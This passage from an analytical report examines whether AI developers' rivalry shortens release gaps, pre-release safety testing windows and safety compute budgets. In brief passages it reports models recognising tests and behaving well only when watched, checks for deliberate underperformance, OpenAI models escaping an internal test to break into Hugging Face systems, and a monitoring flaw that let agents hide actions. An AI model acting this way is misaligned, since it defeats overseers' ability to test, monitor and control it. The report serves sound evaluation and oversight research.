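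The two-point rule ignores new models until one of them beats the last counted record by two points. Epoch AI estimates progress of 14 points a year since September 2024, so two points is about seven weeks of progress. Anthropic never leads under this rule. The threshold is arbitrary, but it is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161, for example, has a range of 158 to 170.

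The last row concerns competition between states. Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average. Changes in that lag would be a more useful measure of the two countries' relative position than which country holds the record.

Although a new record came every 52 days, OpenAI led for 80 per cent of the 838 days, including unbroken runs of 194 and 216 days. These long runs don't show how much pressure OpenAI was under. A company can keep the lead for months because nobody is close, or because it hurries out a new model whenever a rival approaches.

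The size of a lead may be a better measure of racing pressure than how long it lasts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its margin over the second team. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it was seven or eight points ahead of the best model from any other company, or about six months of progress at the recent rate. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, or about a week of progress.

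A one-point lead can disappear when Epoch AI recalculates the index. The news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 had taken the record from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In the data behind its comparison of leads, Epoch AI puts GPT-5.5 Pro back in front, by 161.29 to 161.00. Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as it adds models and benchmarks, so the apparent leader can change without either company doing anything.

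### When a rival moves a date

Records and gaps reflect many decisions at once, but individual episodes can show whether a company changed a release date because of a competitor, if its earlier plans are known.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (it works through a problem at length before answering) that anyone could download. R1 scored within about three points of OpenAI's o1 on the index. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Executives rarely describe a reaction to a competitor so plainly. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, 11 days after R1.

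R1 probably did not bring o3-mini's release forward. Altman had said on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks, and OpenAI kept to that schedule. His later post is good evidence that OpenAI meant to react to R1, but without OpenAI's internal plans, outsiders cannot tell which later releases it moved, if any.

The evidence is stronger for December 2025. Google had taken the record from OpenAI with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. About two weeks later, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo telling staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects such as advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro and only 28 days after GPT-5.1. Press reports said it had planned the release for later in the month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model had been in development for many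 months and that the code red was not why it came out that week.

Both accounts could be largely true if OpenAI had a nearly finished model and released it slightly early. Google's release would then have moved the date by less than three weeks, and would explain little about the months of work before it. Those weeks could still matter a great deal if OpenAI cut them from safety testing. The evidence for this episode combines a rival's action, a written instruction to staff and a reported departure from the schedule, which is close to the mixture of figures and documents that Nioutsikos and colleagues recommend for studying arms races.

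The releases of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 are weaker evidence of racing, although they look more dramatic. Developers take months to build such models, so neither company could have produced one in response to the other's announcement. At most, one company knew or guessed the other's date and moved its own launch by hours or days to avoid losing the day's attention. That would be competition, but it need not have sped up research or shortened testing.

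### Testing whether releases cluster

Rivals would sometimes release models on the same day even if they ignored each other. If two developers each released six models a year, on days chosen at random from about 250 working days, they would have a 14 per cent chance of sharing at least one launch day in a year. But developers don't choose at random. OpenAI released GPT-5 and all five later versions up to GPT-5.5 on Thursdays, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. If both developers used only Thursdays, the chance would rise to 54 per cent.

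A proper test would allow for such habits. The analyst first decides which releases to include and how close together two rivals' releases must be to count as a close pair, say seven days, and then counts the pairs. A computer then repeats the count thousands of times, each time shifting all of one developer's release dates by the same random number of weeks. Each shift keeps the developer's usual gaps and preferred weekday but breaks any connection with the rival's dates. If the real dates produce more close pairs than 95 per cent of the shifted ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

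Releases could cluster more than chance would predict even if no company reacted to another, because companies may all avoid the Christmas holidays or aim for the same conference season. The order of releases helps separate these explanations, since reactions should make releases more common just after a rival's launch than just before it. This test can miss some reactions, because a company that expects a rival's launch may decide to release first.

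OpenAI's record-setting models show how easily a test of whether developers react to rivals can go wrong. Since February 2024, OpenAI has lost the record four times and won it back after 22, 23, 40 and 84 days, a median of about 32. When it broke its own record, the median wait was about 56 days, so it seems to move much faster when it is behind.

Each time a rival took the lead, OpenAI was already partway to its next model. If OpenAI set a record every 56 days regardless of its rivals, it would be 28 days from its next record, on average, when a rival took the lead at a random moment. A median wait of 32 days is therefore roughly what one would expect if OpenAI didn't react. Measuring from OpenAI's own previous record instead is biased the other way, because a long gap gives rivals more time to get in front. That method gives intervals of 65 to 392 days, which would suggest that losing the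 lead slows OpenAI down.

A fairer method would be to compare days on which OpenAI's last record was the same age, for example 40 days, and see whether a new release was more likely if a rival had since taken the lead. But four cases are too few for any statistical method to give a firm answer.

### Forecasting how rivals will react

Analysts of past releases have to guess what rivals would have done if a launch had gone differently. OpenAI tried to estimate this in advance for GPT-4. It was worried about "acceleration risk", the risk that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. It recruited forecasters with good track records and asked how the launch's timing, its publicity and the way the model was sold would affect concrete indicators of that risk.

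Forecasters predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would launching it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions, partly because it was concerned about acceleration, and it released the model in March 2023 without the further delay. It also said recent launches had shown that there are limits to how much a quiet launch helps, especially when a model has new abilities that are easy for people to use.

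The exercise addressed the right kind of question by comparing rivals' likely behaviour under different choices by OpenAI. But it is hard to use as a measurement. OpenAI published the direction of the forecasts without their size, did not list the indicators, and called its approach experimental. Nobody can check the central prediction, because it concerns what would have happened if GPT-4 had come out six months later than it did.

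An outside body could make part of such an exercise checkable by asking forecasters, shortly before a launch and again shortly after, when they expect each rival's next major release. If the forecasts moved three weeks earlier, that shift would be an estimate of the reaction. Comparing the forecasts with the rivals' actual release dates would show over time how reliable the forecasters were. The forecasters might also have learned from the launch how fast the technology was advancing, so the shift would not measure rivalry alone.

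### Why gaps change without any change in rivalry

Release gaps depend on what counts as a release. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not make it generally available until 16 April 2025. Epoch AI uses the April date, which gives o1 a lead of 98 days. Dating o3 from its announcement would cut that lead to three days. If the announced version was as capable as the released one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in March, would never have led, and two of the eight changes in the leading developer would disappear.

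Smaller choices, such as which release date to use, also affect the measured lead. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and a preview version on 31 March. Using the second date, as Epoch AI does in its study of the index's trend, would lengthen o1's lead to 104 days. Analysts will have to make this choice more often as more companies give models to selected customers before releasing them to the public.

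Faster technical progress also shortens the gaps between records. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, a change that roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A two-point improvement takes three months at 8 points a year and seven weeks at 15. Records would have come nearly twice as often even if companies had ignored each other, although rivalry may have caused some of the faster progress.

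Shared suppliers can also cause releases to cluster. Developers that receive the same new generation of chips within a few months of each other may finish training their next models at about the same time. The company that released second would then seem to be reacting to the first.

The hardest problem is still the hidden delay between finishing a model and releasing it, because a lasting cut in that delay shortens only one gap between releases. If a developer finishes a new model every four months and cuts the time it spends checking each one from six months to three, one gap shrinks to a month and all the later gaps are four months again. Anyone watching the release dates would see only a brief speedup, even though every model from then on would get half as much checking.

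## The time given to testing before release

A developer does much of its final safety checking between finishing a model and releasing it. Outsiders can't see most of that period, but developers often let outside evaluators test a model before release, and sometimes they publish how long the evaluators had. The testing window is the time between an evaluator's first access to a model and its release. If rivals make a developer hurry, shortening the window is an obvious way to save time.

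### The report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, the report cited eight people familiar with the matter and described testing as less thorough and short of resources. Some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

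Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI kept testing short because it wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The length of the testing period alone would not show this motive. The sources also described weaker tests. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models (train them further on specialised data) to find out whether someone could use them for purposes such as making biological weapons, but the Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. A former employee also criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before development ends, instead of the version it released.

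OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In these accounts, OpenAI denies that having less time made the testing worse, but doesn't deny that testers had less time.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably overstates the change, because the six months OpenAI spent on safety work for that model is the length of the whole project, not the time each tester had. If ten groups test a model one after another for two weeks each, the project lasts 20 weeks, although no group has more than two. GPT-4's system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, states that the company began recruiting outside experts about seven months before launch, but not how long any of them could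 use the model.

### What the number of days leaves out

The length of a testing window depends on what one counts, even for one evaluator and one model. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, 28 days after METR first received access, but METR described its evaluation as taking three weeks. In a company survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and grades developers' safety practices, OpenAI said the longest continuous access that any outside evaluator had was more than two weeks and no more than three.

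The version tested also matters, because a developer may change an early checkpoint before release. The American and British government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 before its release warned that an updated version might give different results (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators both early checkpoints and the final candidates for launch, which is better because testing the final candidates can catch changes made since the early checkpoints.

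Evaluators can also learn more in a day if they can see more of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. These probabilities can make results less noisy, so the evaluator may need fewer repeated runs. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all the internals and fine-tune the model.

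Evaluators can learn more in three weeks of testing if the developer also shares information than if they can only query the model. METR could read GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it judge whether the model was deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident in its results, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

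### Published windows since 2024

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected published testing times by quoting system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did most of the research and the author spot-checked it, so the dates are only as reliable as those quotations. The table gives calendar access where the dates allow it. "At least" means that only the start of testing is known, and the evaluator may have had access earlier.

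| Model | Release | Evaluator | First access to release | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Not stated | About 1 week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | Not stated | 7 days of access |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days, or 3 weeks by METR's account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 28 days | 3 weeks |
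| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Not stated | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | At least 11 days | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | At least 21 days | 8 days |

UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio is a non-profit that tests models for biological risks. The compilation ends with GPT-5.5, so it does not cover the models released in the summer and autumn of 2026.

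The table does not show a steady decline. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two weeks in November. The British institute's time with Anthropic's models rose from under a week to eight days, then fell to three working days. A trend line through all ten rows would mostly reflect which evaluator tested which company's model.

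Testing windows may still have shortened before the table begins. Outside testers worked on GPT-4o for about ten weeks in total before its release in May 2024, but nobody has published how long each tester had. The Financial Times report, which appeared five days before OpenAI released o3, is also compatible with the table. METR had tested o3 for at least 15 days, but other testers may have had much less time. Developers do not give all evaluators the same amount of time. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, had a week with Claude Opus 4.6, while its British counterpart had three working days.

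Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release, and has indicated that it had less time than that for testing. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it wanted to take significant time to develop. An evaluator's decision not to give a verdict is stronger evidence of too little time than any count of days, because it reflects the work the evaluator needed to do.

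Claude Opus 4.6, which had the shortest testing time in the table, launched on the same day as an OpenAI release. This is consistent with rivalry shortening testing, but it is only one case. A proper test would compare many testing times for the same developer and evaluator to see whether they are shorter when a rival has just released a model or is about to.

### The figures attributed to RAND

A much more precise claim circulating online is that competition has shortened safety evaluations by 40 to 60 per cent across the major developers. EA Crux Project's *Racing Dynamics*, a page in an online wiki, credits the figure to a 2024 "RAND AI Competition Analysis". The same page has a table in which initial safety evaluations fall from 12–16 weeks before 2023 to 4–6 weeks after ChatGPT. It attributes the table to an analysis of developers' public safety reports but doesn't name any of the reports.

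A later research report by the EA Crux Project repeats those week counts and cites the project's own knowledge base as their source. It then describes RAND's estimate of 40 to 60 per cent as independent support, but the cuts in the table range from 68 to 87 per cent, so the two would not match even if both were genuine. Longterm Wiki's *AI Development Racing Dynamics* contains a shorter version, in which developers cut safety work "from 12 weeks to 4-6 weeks". The page's metadata labels that sentence "llmSummary", which suggests that a language model wrote it.

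Neither figure has a traceable primary source, so neither should be used as evidence of racing. Repetition has made the numbers look well supported, but each copy leads back to another page of the same wiki or to a RAND analysis that nobody has located. RAND has published a report on the race to build artificial general intelligence, but its conclusions about incentives come from a theoretical model, not from records of testing times.

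### Twenty business days and thirty days

Developers' testing times can be compared with official standards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, says at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for substantially new systems.

Exactly 20 weekdays passed between METR's first access to GPT-5 and the model's release, which just meets the standard, but METR's three weeks of work came to about 15. No other window in the table is known to reach 20. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 over six weekdays, and the British institute had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the recommended period.

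In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google DeepMind reported that the longest time it gave evaluators to test Gemini 2.5 Pro was between three and five weeks. xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4, the longest of the three companies that gave a figure. But neither company named its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask the evaluators how long they had or what they found, and ranking companies by reported time would favor the answers that are hardest to check.

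A short testing window may be reasonable for a small update. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access and minimal information might be enough when a developer makes a minor change to an existing model, but that large jumps in capability call for more. Testing each of five small updates for 20 days would be a heavy burden, yet 20 days might be too few for a model that can do something new and dangerous. Analysts should therefore compare windows only between releases with similar advances.

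A US presidential order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (R&D World, 2026). Participation is voluntary. The magazine describes the period as "down from 90", presumably referring to an earlier draft.

The order's 30 days are a maximum, so three days of access would fit the wording. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. If the government receives a model on 1 June, partners on 1 July and the public on 1 August, the period under the order is 30 days, but the time before public release is 61 days. Outsiders also may not know which releases to check, because a classified test of hacking ability determines which models the order covers.

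A deadline can also make the amount of testing depend on how fast the evaluator works. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, under which a developer could release its model if the agency did not finish on time, and the agency could not block a release. If CAISI were short of staff, the developer could release the model on the same date whether or not testing was complete, so a full-length testing window would be no evidence that anyone had examined the model properly.

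### The case for and against more time

In July 2026 several evaluators told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They also complained of tight limits on use. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach a cap on requests. If a test needs 200,000 requests and the developer allows 10,000 a day, the test takes 20 days. Raising the cap to 40,000 a day would cut that to five days, so the developer could shorten the testing period by 15 days without removing any tests.

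More time helps most when a new kind of danger calls for a new experiment, which evaluators have to design, correct and repeat. They can rerun existing tests quickly. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time for this work would reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. Apollo's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 supports their argument, since Apollo did not have time to develop experiments.

Longer testing windows have drawbacks. Developers must assign staff to support the evaluators, and wider access creates more chances for trade secrets to leak. Charnock and colleagues think methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and a dedicated liaison, can probably address most of these problems. Delay is harder to avoid. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. Four weeks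 of testing would take up 57 per cent of the 2026 gap, compared with 16 per cent of the 2023 gap, although a developer can test one model while it trains the next.

Longer testing can also delay safety benefits. Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to selected security partners before general release, and Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Thirty more days of government testing before partners had access would have postponed those repairs. This is a reason to give defenders early access, but a weaker reason to shorten testing before general release.

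More time would not solve every problem with testing. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only during tests could do so for a month as easily as for a week. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators must stay on good terms with them. He attributed short windows and limited access to that dependence. Evaluators in this position have little leverage to demand more time, regardless of how hard companies are competing.

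### How weaker testing delays detection

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how testing can miss a danger. In the model, each AI system has a true level of danger on a single scale. Evaluators estimate it as the highest level that any of their tests detects, so they can underestimate the danger but never overestimate it.

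How far they fall short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, meaning how likely they are to pick up each level of danger. In the simplest case sensitivity is the same at every level, and one can call it k. The probability that evaluators notice that a system has passed a threshold T is then

1 − e^(−k(y − T)).

Suppose the threshold is 10 and a system's true level is 11. With a sensitivity of k = 2, evaluators notice the crossing 86 per cent of the time. With k = 1, they notice it only 63 per cent of the time, and the system would have to reach 12 for them to have an 86 per cent chance. Halving the sensitivity therefore doubles how far past the threshold a system must be for evaluators to have the same chance of noticing. It also doubles the average amount by which they underestimate the system's level, from half a unit to 1 unit.

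Bova and colleagues identify competition between developers as one cause of such failures, along with uncertainty about how AI will progress. Competition can keep good tests from accumulating, or stop developers from acting on the results. Market pressure that shortens testing fits the first case, since hurried evaluators will usually run fewer or cruder tests, which lowers k.

In the model, sensitivity depends on the quality of tests as well as the hours spent on them, so if automation doubles what evaluators can detect in a day, half the time gives the same k. To support its reply to the Financial Times, OpenAI would therefore need to show how much more efficient its testing has become, not only state that it has. It could do this by planting known dangerous abilities in an AI model and comparing how often the old and new procedures find them.

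### When a window moves for other reasons

A testing window may shorten without any loss of care because evaluators automate their tests or reuse existing ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists standard evaluations among those used for GPT-5, including METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete and SecureBio's test of virology knowledge. An evaluator that has already built such a test can apply it to the next model in much less time, so a new evaluator may need several weeks for work that an experienced one does in a few days.

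Reusing old tests can also hide a decline in the quality of testing, because evaluators can finish quickly but learn little when models score near the maximum. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the model's safety document, argues that capabilities are advancing much faster than Anthropic can maintain its formal testing. If so, a testing period of constant length would give less protection with each release, even if rivalry stayed the same.

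Missing data create a different bias. Many developers don't publish testing times, and miclchen's compilation covers only models for which someone stated a duration. A company that stops disclosing its testing times therefore drops out of the record just when its practice may have changed. Contracts also limit what outside testers can disclose. OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish about its unreleased models, so it largely controls the evidence on how long they had to test.

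Testing windows measured back from public release also leave out use of the model inside the company. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5 ended after broad internal deployment, when many of its staff were already using the model. xAI reported the opposite order for Grok 4. A company could have a model tested for four weeks before public release and still have exposed its own systems to it for months.

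In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the limits of an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued afterwards that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could cause harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, the time evaluators have with a model before its first internal use matters more than the time they have before its release. Developers rarely publish how long evaluators have before internal use.

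### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could see more of this. They have roughly the same access as employees to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first trial, in March 2026, when one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. After the break-in at Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days inside OpenAI investigating what its agents had done, but they could not question the model involved.

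One researcher each from METR and Redwood also examined OpenAI's monitoring of its agents between 21 July and 11 August. Reuters reported on 22 October that they had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. The exercise lasted about three weeks, like METR's work on GPT-5, but it examined the company's safeguards instead of a model awaiting release, so the two periods are not directly comparable.

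Continuous access makes the length of the testing window even harder to interpret. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems. Suppose such a team can use a model's checkpoints for 90 days before the model is finished, and the company releases it 10 days after finishing it. The team's window is 100 days, while an outside evaluator that received only the finished model would have had 10, even though the company spent the same time on its final checks in both cases. Windows from before and after a developer admits embedded evaluators therefore cannot be treated as one series.

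For a company with embedded evaluators, a more useful measure would be how many working days they spent testing the final version, and whether they began before most of the staff could use it. They could also record when the developer finished each model, since release dates alone don't show how long it waited to release it. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and suggest that embedded evaluators could eventually check whether developers keep promises about their pace.

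The terms of publication determine whether outsiders would learn any of this. Reuters reported on 15 October that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public. SecureBio, which has a lower tier of access, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. After the summer exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not disclose what OpenAI had removed. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them.

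## Staff, computing power and money spent on safety and security

Outside testing is a small part of what a developer spends on safety and security. The developer also pays its own researchers to study how models go wrong, gives them computing power for experiments, and guards its systems against intruders. If rivals push a developer to take less care, the resources for this work should shrink relative to those for making models more capable. People who want to check this usually ask for the ratio of safety effort to total research effort.

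The invented figures below show why a change in this ratio is hard to interpret.

| Invented developer | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | $100 million | $200 million |
| All research spending | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| Safety share of spending | 10% | 5% |
| Safety researchers | 50 of 500 | 150 of 1,000 |
| Safety share of researchers | 10% | 15% |

The company's safety spending doubled while safety's share of research spending halved, so the company and a critic could each cite a true figure. The doubling shows that the company did not cut safety spending to fund a race. Safety's share fell because spending on other research grew much faster, which could result from a race, but also from training becoming more expensive and the resulting models selling well. Safety's share of staff rose in the same year, which could happen if most of the new money bought chips and safety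 work mainly needed people.

In year 2 the company spent $200 million of its $4 billion research budget on safety, or 5 per cent. An outsider cannot tell from that share how rivalry affected the company's spending. Without a close rival, it might have spent the same $200 million on safety out of a $2 billion budget, in which case rivalry doubled its research budget and did not change its safety budget. Or it might have spent $400 million out of $4 billion, in which case rivalry halved its safety budget and did not increase its research budget.

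### Deciding what to count

Much safety work also improves the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI follow human intentions, and it also helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use. A company could honestly count the same training run as safety work or as product development.

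Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly publish audited figures for how they use their computing power. Under their rule, work with any capability benefit counts as capability work, even if it also makes models safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to count doubtful projects as capability work, because they want a definition that could support a limit on capability research. If doubtful projects were exempt, companies could avoid the limit by relabeling their work. The rule is too strict as a measure of how much care developers take, because a project that made a model less likely to deceive its users would count as capability research if it also made the model a better programmer.

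The total against which safety work is measured is just as open to dispute. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses "AI R&D" to mean work that improves capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also includes safety and security research. This difference matters little while safety is a small share. For example, 6 units of safety work are 6 per cent of a total of 100 that includes them, and 6.4 per cent of the remaining 94.

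It matters far more whether the total includes computing power used to serve customers, because the same chips can run experiments or answer users' questions. In a made-up example from Dean and Larsen, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 4 per cent for other research and 4 per cent for filters that check for misuse. Another 19 per cent serves customers, 2 per cent both serves customers and feeds back into training, and 7 per cent is idle. The company could report any of the following safety shares.

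| Counted as safety | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Research without capability benefits | All computing power | 4% |
| Research without capability benefits | All research | 6% |
| The same research plus misuse filters | All computing power | 8% |
| The same research plus misuse filters | All research plus misuse filters | 11% |

A company that switched from the top row to the bottom row between reports would appear to have nearly tripled its safety effort, even if its work hadn't changed. Even the top row may overstate safety effort, since research without capability benefits can include narrow product development as well as safety.

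### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

OpenAI made the best-known commitment of computing power to safety in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

Those last words fixed the total in July 2023, but OpenAI's computing power kept growing. Suppose the company had 100 units that year and doubled its supply annually, giving it 1,500 unit-years over the four years. If the promise meant 20 units in every year, the team would receive 80 unit-years, or about 5 per cent of the total. If it meant 20 unit-years spread over the whole period, the team would receive little more than 1 per cent. Under either reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise to the letter while giving the team a far smaller share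 than most people would have assumed from "20 per cent".

In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips, and that the team never used close to the computing power it had been promised. The report cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team. One of them said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year, or little at first and most at the end. OpenAI had dissolved the team that month, after both of the team's leaders resigned.

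The episode is good evidence that safety research got less computing power when chips were scarce. It is weaker evidence of racing, because the refusals do not show what OpenAI used the chips for instead. It might have used them to train a model before Google could, or to keep ChatGPT running for customers who had already paid, which a monopoly with too few chips would also have been under pressure to do.

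### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). The share was about 12 per cent for research that AI itself was driving. Safety work here includes alignment (making models act as people intend), interpretability (studying their internal workings) and evaluations (Infobae, *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo*, 2026).

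Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls both figures conservative and accepts that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on human expertise. A researcher who spends a month thinking about how a model might deceive its overseers uses almost no computing power, while one training run can occupy a large cluster for weeks. The 6 per cent therefore probably understates the share of Anthropic's research staff who work on safety, though by how much is unknown.

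One week is also a short sample. Suppose a developer normally uses 100 units of computing power a week for research, 6 of them for safety, and then starts a training run that uses another 100 a week. Safety's share falls to 3 per cent until the run ends, although safety research still gets 6 units. A year of weekly figures would average out these swings. Analysts could also use them to check whether the share drops after a rival's release, which comes closer to testing whether the developer reacts to rivals. Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish its metrics regularly.

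Even a long series could mislead if the mix of research changes. If AI-driven research is part of the total and used a quarter of the research computing power in July, about 4 per cent of the rest must have gone to safety to give 6 per cent overall. If AI-driven research then grew to half of the total, with safety's share still about 12 per cent there and 4 per cent elsewhere, the overall share would rise to 8 per cent. Safety would appear to have become a higher priority, although the company had only handed more of its research to AI.

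The figures also became less precise as others repeated them. The Bloomberg reporter Shirin Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12 per cent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". The range was a share of research computing only, and it covered several kinds of safety research, which she described as monitoring. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Taking 6 per cent of that gives about $440 million, but this wrongly treats all the spending as research computing. If half of the computing power served customers, the safety part would be nearer $220 million.

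Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down. This bears more directly on racing than the percentages do, because it implies that some of the current figures depend on the absence of an agreement between Anthropic and its rivals. However, the remark covers all three of the company's measurements, including how much research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents, and it does not give the size or direction of the change. If Anthropic published the safety share it would choose under such an agreement, the gap between that share and 6 per cent would be a direct, though self-reported, estimate of how intense the race is.

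### What investors have learned

Documents for investors should be more reliable than blog posts, because misleading investors can be expensive. Dean and Larsen therefore want computing figures included in financial disclosures. But a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September 2026 did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The draft did acknowledge that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

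The figures newspapers took from the public version, filed on 26 October, do not fill this gap. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* gives computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, but these cover far more than safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* mentions a $200 million commitment to work with governments on AI's economic and social effects, but this does not pay for making models safer.

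Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. It must therefore balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its work and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, but this duty sets no minimum for safety spending.

Investors' preferences may also shape what a company says about safety spending. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) read Anthropic's S-1 filing closely and thought that it played down the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety. If he is right, Anthropic has reason to make its safety spending sound larger to the public than to shareholders. A single audited figure given to both audiences would be more credible than either account.

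### Counting people and papers

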